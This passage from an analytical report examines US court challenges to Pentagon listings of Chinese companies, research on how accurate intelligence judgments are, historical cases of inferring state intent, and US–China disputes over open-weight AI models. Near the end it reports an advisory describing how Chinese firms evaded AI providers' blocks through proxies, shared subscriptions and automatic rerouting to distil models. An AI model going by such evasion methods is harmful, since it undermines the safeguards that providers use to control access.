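The government had argued that a warning would give companies time to hide their ties to the Chinese state, for example by moving assets into new firms. This is a real risk with some companies, but Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it had known for months that the department was interested in it. The government could not explain what more Hesai would hide if it also saw the evidence.

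DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier because it made a different argument. DJI said the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because it still led the world drone market. Hesai instead pointed out that the law automatically excluded it from some government contracts, and the judges accepted that exclusion as a legal injury in itself.

The judges left Hesai's listing in place while the department corrected its procedure. They did not decide whether the evidence was good enough, so the ruling does not show whether Hesai works with the Chinese military. It could still improve future listings, because a company is well placed to spot mistakes about its own shareholders and customers.

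### WuXi AppTec's misread sources

WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug makers and gets about 70% of its revenue from American customers. It met Defense Department officials in 2024 and again in November 2025, and answered their written questions. A month before the second meeting, the deputy defense secretary had told Congress that WuXi should be on the department's list of Chinese military companies, but WuXi did not know this. The department listed the company in June 2026 with a one-sentence justification, and WuXi saw the internal report behind the decision only after suing.

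The report made three claims, and Boasberg checked each against the source it cited.

| What the department's report claimed | What its source recorded |
|---|---|
| A fund run by a state-owned aerospace group held 5.32% of WuXi | The fund had put 5.32% of its own money into WuXi shares |
| WuXi received approval for drug studies and ran them with five universities under the defense-science agency | Other organizations, mostly global drug companies, had applied for approval, and WuXi was an outside laboratory |
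| A WuXi subsidiary received approval to run a study with a military hospital | The Danish company Novo Nordisk had applied, and the subsidiary was one of three outside laboratories |

WuXi calculated that the fund had bought about $200,000 of its shares, or 0.001% of the company, not 5.32%. A 5.32% stake would have cost about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. Boasberg did not rely on these figures, which were outside the official record, but an official could have found the mistake by checking the fund's size.

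He tested the claim about the universities by applying it to another institution. According to the same source, the University of Michigan had applied for approval of a study at a hospital affiliated with Peking University, one of the five universities. Michigan's role in its study was more central than WuXi's, so by the department's reasoning, Michigan would also be a Chinese military company.

Contreras had made much the same point with the chili sauce maker. Both judges used the comparison to show that the evidence proved too little. DJI had cited Volkswagen mainly to argue that it was treated unequally, which is harder to win on in court. Analysts can ignore this distinction when they use the test.

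Boasberg blocked the listing on August 7. Customers had already canceled projects or begun moving them to competitors, and he doubted that they would return, because changing suppliers midway through developing a drug is slow and expensive. The department took WuXi off the list in November to comply with his order, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List* (2026). Boasberg did not clear the company of every security concern, and he said the department could list it again if it described the evidence accurately.

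### What is now enough for a listing

In December 2024, Congress made it much easier to list companies. It added affiliation to the first category and defined it as being "in close formal or informal association", which is close to the meaning the government had proposed in Xiaomi's case and Contreras had rejected. Congress also added to the Chinese agencies that count, and allowed the department to treat a company as a military-civil fusion contributor because China had named it a "Single Champion", a title for manufacturers that lead a narrow market.

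The same amendments required the department to publish a justification for each listing. The June 2026 list, in the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, was the first lasting version to include these justifications. Most are only a sentence or two long, but they show what the department now considers sufficient. The last column below is a judgment about how useful each reason would be to an outside analyst, assuming it is accurate.

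| Published justification | Example | Value as evidence of military work |
|---|---|---|
| The state gave it a title | Autel Robotics, JA Solar | Low |
| It is indirectly affiliated with the industry ministry | Quectel | Low |
| It is affiliated with the industry ministry and indirectly with the state-assets commission | Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime | Low |
| The state-assets commission indirectly owns it | SMIC | Low without further facts |
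| It is indirectly affiliated with the army | Tencent | Unclear, because the notice does not describe the tie |
| It has a military production license, along with other ties | Geosun | High |
| It officially acts for the army, along with other ties | COSCO Shipping | High |

Autel Robotics, a drone maker, is on the list solely because China named it a "Little Giant", a title for specialized smaller companies. JA Solar, which makes solar panels, is listed because it has that title and one other. In 2021 the government could not justify a listing by citing an official honor for a chief executive and a plan to invest in new technology, but five years later the department considered an official honor for the company sufficient by itself.

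A title given to a company is better evidence than Lei's award, because it can bring money and shows that officials want the company to grow. But it only shows that the state supports an industry. China wants to lead the world in solar panels for commercial reasons as well, and JA Solar's entry describes no military customer, product or research project.

A title alone may not hold up in court. In Hesai's case, a district judge read the law as also requiring proof that the company contributes to China's defense industry. The appeals judges in DJI's case assumed the same without deciding it, because both sides agreed on it. A Shanghai compliance lawyer expects a lawsuit by the memory chip maker CXMT to test whether broad ties to the industry ministry or the state-assets commission are enough, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026).

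Readers also can't judge the quality of the evidence from the published justifications. WuXi's entry described indirect state ownership and indirect affiliation with the army in the same flat language as many other entries, but its sources supported neither claim. Tencent's entry could rest on a similar mistake or on excellent intelligence.

### What a court ruling can prove

The government can win these cases with fairly weak evidence. It needs only "substantial evidence", enough that a reasonable person might accept the conclusion, and judges defer further when national security is involved. A judge who thinks a listing is probably wrong must still uphold it if it passes that test. So when the D.C. Circuit accepted that DJI received state benefits, it was not finding that DJI probably did.

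The government's defeats reveal more about its methods when the standard is this low. Xiaomi and WuXi won because the department's stated reasons were poor even by that standard, and they did not have to prove that they had no military ties. Judges consider only the reasons the department gave at the time, so the government can lose to a company that does work for the Chinese military if officials explained the listing badly.

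The court may read the classified evidence against DJI without showing it to the company, so the public may never learn why the department thinks DJI contributes to China's defense industry. Outsiders can judge the reasoning in WuXi's case with more confidence because the government identified no classified evidence there.

These four companies are also a poor sample of the list. A company that sells mainly to civilians has reason to sue, because it has a lot to lose from being listed and the evidence against it is likely to be weak. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker on the same list, has much less to gain from suing. The four lawsuits therefore show that the department makes serious mistakes, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

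Even an accurate listing is little evidence of Beijing's intent, because the law allows a company to be listed without proof of what Beijing wants. China Cargo Airlines is on the list because of its ties to the state-assets commission, including indirect ownership. A judge could confirm those ties without learning whether anyone in the Chinese government had ever asked the airline to carry something for the army.

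## Past judgments of intent and how they turned out

In the lawsuits over the Pentagon's list, courts examined officials' reasons within a few years, before anyone could know what China would do. Researchers can check older judgments about foreign states against what happened and against archives that have since opened. They have used these judgments to study which evidence officials rely on and how often their estimates are right, but have rarely been able to determine whether a judgment of intent itself was correct. Individual cases are therefore still useful.

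### What leaders and intelligence agencies pay attention to

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) draws on about 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judged an adversary's intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and during Reagan's second term, as the Cold War was ending.

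She compared three theories about what evidence changes people's minds. In the first, observers respond to costly acts, such as withdrawing from a foreign war. In the second, they respond to changes in the adversary's military strength. The third, her own, is that attention is selective. Leaders favor vivid personal evidence and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies favor what they are best at measuring, usually weapons. Her theory fit the three cases best.

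Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Hitler in September 1938 and wrote to his sister that "here was a man who could be relied upon". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence, and they were right. Chamberlain changed his mind the following March, when Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, breaking an assurance Hitler had given him in person.

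Britain's military chiefs made the mistake of judging the danger of war mainly by counting German forces. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it went to war in September 1939.

Existing beliefs also affected how officials interpreted the same events. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, still thought the Soviet Union was expansionist after its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made major concessions. Reagan himself came to trust Gorbachev, partly because of their private meetings. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan as opportunism, which fit what he already believed, but the invasion drastically changed Carter's view.

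Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in American intelligence estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate how many weapons Moscow would build, and then used those estimates to infer its intentions.

Three cases can't establish how common these habits are. In all three, a democracy was judging a dictatorship, and the British evidence is weaker because the Foreign Office, not the military chiefs, was responsible for political intelligence. Yarhi-Milo also chose not to assess who had judged correctly, because she would first have had to establish what Nazi and Soviet leaders believed they intended. But her finding helps explain why people in one government can disagree about a foreign company. A minister who has met its chief executive and an analyst who has counted its military contracts may be relying on different evidence.

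### How well officials judge uncertainty

Other researchers have asked how accurate officials' judgments are. They usually start with calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated analyst gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them will happen. One judgment isn't enough to tell whether someone is well calibrated, because about three in ten events with a 70% chance should fail to happen.

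Researchers often combine calibration and knowledge in a single number, the Brier score. For one judgment it is

*Brier score* = (*probability given* − *outcome*)²

where the outcome is 1 if the statement was true or the event happened, and 0 if not. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.81. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything will always score 0.25.

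Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four institutions that train senior national security staff. Each official judged how likely 30 to 40 statements were to be true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. This produced 63,130 judgments.

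The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true only 58% of the time, and when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They did know something about the subjects, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence canceled out the benefit of that knowledge. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

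They were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were given. Friedman asked some officials to estimate the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and others to estimate the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%. An official may therefore give a higher probability of state direction if asked "Did Beijing order this?" than if asked "Did the company decide this for itself?"

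Overconfidence of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose a government thinks a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed threat, so that it should restrict a company only if the chance of a strategic purpose is above 80%. An official who puts the chance at 90% will recommend the restriction. But if such judgments are right only 58% of the time, the government should not impose it.

Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved the average score from 0.291 to 0.274, a large gain for so little effort. Answering 50% to every question would still have scored better.

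Canadian intelligence analysts did far better in a study of real reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. In one forecast, an analyst gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division checked the outcomes.

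The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of the forecasts. Their average Brier score was 0.074, better than the 0.240 they would have scored by always forecasting the overall rate at which such events happened. When they were miscalibrated, they were mostly too cautious. For example, many of their 75% forecasts should have been closer to 90%.

Friedman's officials gave quick answers to general questions, many of them probably outside their own fields, whereas the Canadians were specialists writing about their own regions, and managers and colleagues reviewed their work. The Canadian result is probably the better guide to a carefully prepared intelligence report, though it comes from one small office. Friedman's result is more relevant to a minister or general who reads about a company and forms a view within hours.

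### Why these scores don't measure judgments of intent

The Canadian reports contained 3,881 judgments. About a quarter were explanations, such as what had probably caused an event, and another 15% were conditional forecasts about what would follow if something else happened. Mandel and Barnes scored neither kind. They also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were too ambiguous. Counting those as partly right or wrong raised the Brier score only to 0.090.

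Judgments about why a company released a model or cut its prices are among the unscored explanations. Friedman's questions did not test judgments of motive either, because anyone could eventually look up the answers.

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, came closer to scoring judgments of intent. He compared 199 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons with what the countries did. Close to 80% were correct, but the early ones were much less accurate. According to his online appendix, predictions made in 1957 and 1958 that a country would pursue nuclear weapons were right only 44% of the time, compared with 84% for those made from 1960 to 1966.

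In the 1950s the estimates wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries, including Canada, Belgium and Japan, at least twice each. Miller credits the later improvement mostly to analysts learning from such mistakes. New spy satellites don't explain it well, because they were aimed at other countries and a photograph of a reactor can't show whether its owner wants electricity or a bomb.

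This is the best evidence that governments can learn to judge intent, but the 199 judgments were not independent, since 40 concerned West Germany or Japan, and about a fifth of all the judgments in the estimates were too vague to score. Judgments about nuclear weapons programs are also unusually easy to score, because the programs are large and outsiders usually learn of them eventually, whereas a government's quiet instruction to a company might never come to light.

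### Five cases

The cases in the table are closer to inferring state intent from what companies do. In each, outsiders could see production, purchases, research or sales but had to infer the purpose.

| Case | Behavior seen | Inference | Rival explanation at the time | Outcome | Error, and what people still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers, 1955–57 | New heavy bombers at Moscow air displays | Moscow was rushing to build a large bomber force | It would build few bombers and turn to missiles | At most 150 bombers and 50 tankers | False alarm; little dispute |
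| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–92 | A ministry and eight companies set out to build AI computers | A national drive could give Japan the lead in computing | An ambitious research project that the companies doubted | Working prototypes that industry hardly used | False alarm about the threat, though not about the aim; the value of the research is disputed |
| Iraq's aluminum tubes, 2001–03 | Orders for high-strength tubes | Iraq was building centrifuges to enrich uranium | The tubes were for artillery rockets | They were for rockets | False alarm; little dispute |
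| Gazprom's gas storage, 2021 | Its European storage sites were unusually empty | Germany saw no threat to its gas supply | Russia was preparing to put pressure on Europe | Invasion of Ukraine and gas cuts in 2022 | Probably a missed threat; the motive in 2021 is disputed |
| Crypto AG, 1970–2018 | A Swiss company sold encryption machines | It was an ordinary, neutral supplier | A foreign intelligence service had rigged the machines | The CIA and German intelligence owned it | Missed threat; little dispute about the ownership |

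### Soviet bombers

Soviet aircraft factories belonged to the state, so nobody doubted who controlled them. American analysts still misjudged what the state wanted. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of the period, describes a 1955 air display in Moscow at which the Soviets apparently had only ten Bison bombers in existence and flew them past several times in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20 and, allowing for aircraft that were not ready to fly, could assume that Moscow had up to 40.

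Analysts already expected the Soviet Union to build a large force of jet bombers by the end of the decade, and the display suggested that it was ahead of schedule. A second bomber, the Bear, appeared at another air show that July. Between 1955 and 1957, American estimates projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers within a few years, according to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that it used as tankers.

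The American estimates relied heavily on assumptions about Soviet intent. In a March 1956 estimate, the intelligence agencies reasoned that Soviet leaders would feel obliged to threaten American nuclear forces, would have to rely mainly on aircraft to do so, and would therefore put great effort into long-range bombers. The agencies acknowledged in the same document that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, but they gave this possibility too little weight. It turned out to be correct.

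Better evidence soon arrived, but the estimates were slow to change. CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (May 1957) put the number in service at 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. The previous year's estimate had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The memo expressed doubt about the long-term figure of 800 but favored collecting evidence for several more months before publishing a correction.

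John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, compared the next two annual estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate projected 250 to 450 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959, and the 1958 estimate cut this to 100 to 150. By then analysts believed that Moscow had probably decided "within the last year or so" to give up a rapid buildup. They may have been right, but this explanation was also the one that made their earlier estimates look most reasonable.

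The alarm had affected American plans in the meantime. In 1956, according to Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown*, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the production goal for the B-52 bomber from 17 a month to 20. He later cut it to 15, saying that intelligence had overestimated Soviet production.

Garthoff attributes the mistake to poor information, wrong assumptions about what the Soviet military needed, and a preference for the worst plausible case. Officials thought that an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only leave the country with more defense than it needed. In the same years, however, they underestimated the number of Soviet medium bombers, which could threaten Europe but had trouble reaching the United States.

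A similar mistake followed with missiles. After the Soviet Union paused its long-range missile tests in 1958, the CIA, Army and Navy thought its engineers had run into problems. The Air Force thought the missile was finished and that Moscow was already deploying it. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Air Force was wrong. A 1957 estimate had allowed for up to 500 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, but Moscow had four.

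### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer that could reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. Eight large electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, lent researchers to a central institute. The ministry had recently helped Japanese companies catch up with American ones in memory chips, so foreigners took the plan seriously.

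In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take the lead in computing and urged the United States to respond. Feigenbaum was a leading expert in the field, but he had also helped found companies that sold AI software, so he stood to benefit from an American program.

The United States did respond. American companies formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Texas led by a retired admiral who had been deputy director of the CIA. In 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law for joint research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion over a decade on machine intelligence, including a self-driving military vehicle and an electronic assistant for pilots. Some of DARPA's managers had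 wanted a program like this anyway, and Japan's plan helped them persuade Congress.

Foreigners understood the ministry's aim, because it had announced at an international conference that it wanted Japan to lead the next generation of computing. But they overestimated its chances of success and how committed the companies were. The companies were doubtful from the start, and the government paid for nearly all of the work, roughly $400 million. The institute did build working parallel computers, but ordinary machines had improved so quickly that few customers had a reason to buy specialized ones. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software free to anyone who wanted it.

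The companies' reluctance made them look like instruments of the state, and the ministry did influence their actions. But the ministry wanted a stronger computer industry, not military or coercive power over the United States.

Historians still disagree about the project's value. Its defenders point to the researchers it trained and to its early work on parallel computing. The American programs were a response to a false alarm, but some of their money paid for useful research.

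### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, and Jordanian authorities seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The alloy was strong enough for centrifuges, and Iraq had asked for very precise dimensions and seemed to be paying more than a simple rocket would justify.

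A good rival explanation was that the tubes were for artillery rockets, which Iraq had made from tubes of the same alloy and size since the 1980s. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to make good centrifuges, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. An American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and required similar precision, so anyone who checked it could have seen that precise dimensions were weak evidence of a nuclear program.

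The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 adopted the majority view and recorded the objections. In March 2003, shortly before the American invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. After the war, the American-led team that searched for Iraqi weapons also concluded that rockets were the best explanation. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 strongly criticized the judgment that the tubes were for centrifuges.

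Friedman suggests that analysts concentrated on the chance that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, when they should have compared the chances that the tubes were for centrifuges, rockets or something else. His survey supports this, since officials were too ready to accept whichever statement they were asked about. But listing the alternatives would not have been enough in this case, because the government's own experts had already proposed the correct explanation and most of the agencies rejected it.

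An earlier underestimate probably contributed to the mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear program had been far more advanced than Western intelligence had believed. This discovery gave analysts good reason to distrust Iraqi denials, but it also made it easier for them to misread ordinary military purchases as nuclear ones.

### Gazprom's empty storage sites

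European gas companies normally fill their underground storage in summer and empty it in winter. In 2021 most of them stored less than usual because gas was scarce and expensive. Gazprom, Russia's majority state-owned gas company, controlled some of the storage sites, including the largest one in Germany, and these were much emptier than the rest.

Fatih Birol, the head of the International Energy Agency, said in January 2022 that Gazprom controlled about a tenth of the European Union's gas storage capacity but was responsible for about half of the shortfall in stored gas. He thought Russia could send Europe at least a third more gas, and pointed out that the low deliveries coincided with rising tension over Ukraine.

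There were also ordinary explanations. Gazprom was delivering what its long-term contracts required. Russia had to refill its own storage after a cold winter, and a fire had damaged one of Gazprom's plants in Siberia. Selling less gas at record prices could also have made commercial sense, because a dominant supplier can earn more by keeping its product scarce. Gazprom made a record profit that year. Others suspected a political motive short of war, namely to hurry German approval of Nord Stream 2, a new pipeline from Russia.

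In October 2021, Germany's economics ministry found that certifying the Nord Stream 2 pipeline would not endanger the security of gas supplies. Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. During 2022 it cut off gas to several European countries, and by early September it had stopped deliveries to Germany through the original Nord Stream pipeline.

Most people now see the empty storage as preparation for this pressure, and they may be right. But the invasion does not prove it, because Gazprom could have kept its stocks low for profit or to win approval for the pipeline, and Moscow could have exploited the shortage later. No public Russian document settles the question.

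Germany could have made a better decision without settling whether Russia was planning to use gas as a weapon. Suppose an analyst in 2021 had put the chance of such a plan at 10%, and had judged empty storage three times as likely with the plan as without it. Seeing the empty storage would have raised the chance to only 25%, but that would have been enough to justify requiring companies to fill their storage, because a winter without gas would have been so harmful. Germany passed such a law in 2022, when gas was even more expensive.

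### Crypto AG

For most of the Cold War, many governments encrypted their diplomatic and military messages with machines from Crypto AG, a company in Zug, Switzerland. More than 120 countries bought from it over the years, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. Switzerland was neutral, and the company looked like an ordinary manufacturer.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, through a foundation in Liechtenstein. They had its machines designed so that American and German codebreakers could read the messages. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. The Washington Post and the German and Swiss broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed the arrangement in February 2020, using internal histories from both agencies. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed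 the main facts that November and found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned the company.

Some of Crypto AG's customers had been suspicious for decades. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He did not know who owned the company, because only a few people there did. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. The company denied it, and many governments kept buying its machines.

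The usual checks on ownership, law and official ties would have revealed little about Crypto AG. The company had no known state shareholder and was based in a neutral country, and most of its staff could honestly deny working for an intelligence service. It was also profitable, so an analyst looking for acts against the company's own interest would have found few. Flaws in the machines were the best physical evidence, but as with Huawei's equipment, a customer who found one would have had trouble proving it was deliberate.

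### Why the cases give no error rate

Three of the five cases are false alarms and two are missed or probably missed threats, but these numbers don't show how often governments make either mistake. People remember these cases because somebody was badly wrong. Hardly anyone remembers the nine American judgments about nuclear ambitions in Norway and Switzerland, all of which Miller counted as correct.

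Missed threats are also harder to discover than false alarms. When a predicted bomber force never appears, the mistake is obvious within a few years, whereas Crypto AG's secret lasted half a century. Without the leaked histories, a researcher might still count the governments that trusted the company as having judged it correctly.

This effect could be large. Suppose governments raise 50 false alarms and miss 50 threats, and outsiders eventually discover 80% of the false alarms but only 20% of the missed threats. The public record would contain 40 false alarms and 10 missed threats. A historian relying on it would conclude that governments were four times as likely to exaggerate a danger as to overlook one, even though the two mistakes were equally common.

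A warning can also change the outcome it predicts. American estimates in the 1950s predicted that West Germany would seek its own nuclear weapons or an independent European force, and Miller counts them as mistakes because West Germany did neither. But American opposition helped hold West Germany back. If officials used the estimates to decide where to apply pressure, they may have made a good judgment of intent look like a false alarm. A warning can also provoke the behavior it predicts, which makes a bad judgment look good.

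To estimate an error rate, an agency would have to record all of its judgments when it makes them, including the routine ones, and check them later by rules set in advance. The Canadian office did this for its forecasts. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are. An agency would also have to review its judgments about companies again years later, because the reasons for a decision often come out long after it is made. If it judged in 2026 that a price cut was commercial, it might have to look at the case again in 2036.

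## How the United States and China read each other's AI companies

American and Chinese analysts are now trying to infer the other government's intent from how its AI companies behave, and nobody will be able to check most of their conclusions for years. In Washington, the main dispute is over why Chinese companies give away some of their best models. Chinese military researchers have also studied American companies, and often treated a company's product as a measure of what the American state can do.

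### The case that open models are a state strategy

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee made the most detailed official case that Beijing wants foreigners to depend on Chinese AI in their November 2026 report. In the committees' account, American companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best American ones, and build them into their products. The terms get worse once replacing the models has become slow and expensive. The committees think Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones spread the same way. They announced the report in a press release titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

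The committees received documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). These companies can explain why Americans adopt the models, but they have no special knowledge of why Chinese developers release them. To infer the developers' motives, the committees rely on Chinese policy documents, company finances, license terms and links to the army, each of which also has a commercial explanation.

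| What the committees cite | Commercial explanation | What would separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| The State Council called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" | Companies were already releasing models to catch up and win developers | A company that had planned to keep a model closed opens it after an official instruction |
| Researchers at a state academy wrote of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" | Software companies everywhere try to make customers reluctant to leave | Officials gave companies this plan before the releases began |
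| State funds, state shareholders and cheap computing support developers that lose money | Startups lose money to win customers, and have to match their rivals' prices | State investors cover losses that private investors refuse to fund, on condition that the models stay open |
| New licenses make some large users negotiate separate agreements | Developers need revenue | The terms depend on a customer's country, not its size |
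| Zhipu has links to the army's Cyberspace Force | The army is another customer | The army gets stronger models than the public, or gets them earlier |

### Why companies might release their models anyway

Stanford HAI and DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes two shocks to Chinese labs in late 2022. In October the US government restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of chipmaking equipment, and in November OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The labs were behind and short of chips. Stanford HAI and DigiChina found that many of them built their first models on Meta's Llama, so they knew from experience how quickly developers take up a good open model.

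DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much attention an open release could bring. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that other startups wanted the same attention because it helps them attract investors and staff. Releasing the weights also eases computing shortages like the one Moonshot had in July 2026. Alibaba has a different reason for offering its Qwen models for free, which is that people who build on them may later buy its cloud services.

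An earlier report by the House Select Committee on China supports the point about computing capacity. It blamed China's weak chipmaking equipment for the country's "dependence on foreign cloud compute, and lagging model capabilities".

Open models also improve as more people use them, and Luong describes a loop in which these improvements attract more users. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models on Hugging Face. A company would want such a loop for profit and a government for influence, so its existence doesn't show who planned it.

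Beijing benefits from open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes them as part of a national strategy that protects China against American chip bans, helps its own AI chip industry and spreads its technical standards in developing countries. But Beijing would have these reasons to support open models even if the companies had thought of the idea first. China's oil companies went abroad before the state made foreign expansion a national strategy, and its AI companies may also have moved before the state did. Alibaba began releasing Qwen weights in 2023 and DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but the State Council did not issue its directive until August 2025.

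However, officials encouraged openness before the directive. In his July 2026 speech, Xi used the phrase "open source and openness", which Webster traces to the 2017 national AI plan, where it referred to sharing technology more generally. The timing is therefore evidence that the government did not order the first releases, but not that they lacked official support.

### How strong the committees' evidence is

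Scholars often describe a company's success as if someone had planned it, and Chinese scholars also have reason to present popular products as part of national policy. The state academy's phrases sound incriminating, but they would be much stronger evidence of state intent if officials had used them in instructions to companies.

State money is better evidence, because it can keep a company giving away models after one with only private funding would have stopped. But private investors are funding losses too. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and investors who could read their accounts bought the shares. American AI developers have also lost large sums trying to win customers. State money probably lets Chinese developers charge less for longer, which is state support. To show state direction, the committees would need evidence that a company wanted to close its models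 but kept them open because a state investor insisted.

The changes in license terms fit the commercial explanation well. Webster reports that with Qwen 3.8, Alibaba followed Moonshot in seeking a share of the revenue from outside companies that host its models. Meta's Llama license had already required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. The committees see the new terms as the point at which Beijing begins to benefit from its strategy. But if Beijing uses low prices to create dependence and higher prices to exploit it, any price fits the theory. The theory would be easier to test if the committees had predicted when the terms would change and for whom.

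Zhipu's military links are more serious. The committees devote an annex to the company and the Cyberspace Force, the branch of the army responsible for cyber operations, and note that the US Commerce Department has put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Evidence that Zhipu worked with military hackers would show that it was willing to serve the army. It would not explain why Zhipu publishes its models, since a state that saw a model as a weapon would have reason to keep it from the American military. The two facts support different conclusions, so combining them makes the case look stronger than it is.

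The same caution applies to harm done with Chinese models. The committees report that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026, using a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The breaches are good evidence that open models can be dangerous, but little evidence of why Beijing allowed this one's release, since anyone can download it. Army contractors can download it too, as in the tenders that Cheung and Lau found.

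Some of the evidence is much weaker. Jamestown Foundation's *China's AI Ambitions* notes that DeepSeek and its parent company are in a heavily subsidized technology corridor in Hangzhou, and that DeepSeek's presence in Beijing has prompted online speculation about state support. Many ordinary technology companies are in the same corridor, and a Beijing office is an obvious choice for a company that wants to hire AI researchers.

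Beijing has at least chosen not to stop the releases. Webster argues that the government could have stopped them, and infers that officials did not consider models such as Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote in July that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights. Webster thinks such surprise may be better evidence about the observer's theory of Chinese leaders than about the leaders themselves. In the speech that praised openness, Xi also called for "security and controllability", and Webster concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

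Chinese state media can present a model's release as a political success after the fact, regardless of who decided to release it. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyze a break-in by an AI agent built with OpenAI technology, because leading American models had refused to help. Chen, Tao and Chen (2026), writing in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said the episode showed the value of China's vision of open AI. Zhipu could not have known about the break-in when it released the model.

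The committees are right that Beijing has a "deliberate" strategy if they mean only that it endorses open models and helps pay for them. The evidence does not show that Beijing made companies release models they would have preferred to keep closed. Alibaba's decision to close some of its best models in the spring of 2026 is evidence that Beijing did not.

### Distillation as company practice or state campaign

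A similar dispute concerns how Chinese companies train their models, and in particular distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In April 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors based mostly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

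That September, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation (2026) that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies used proxy services known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked them.

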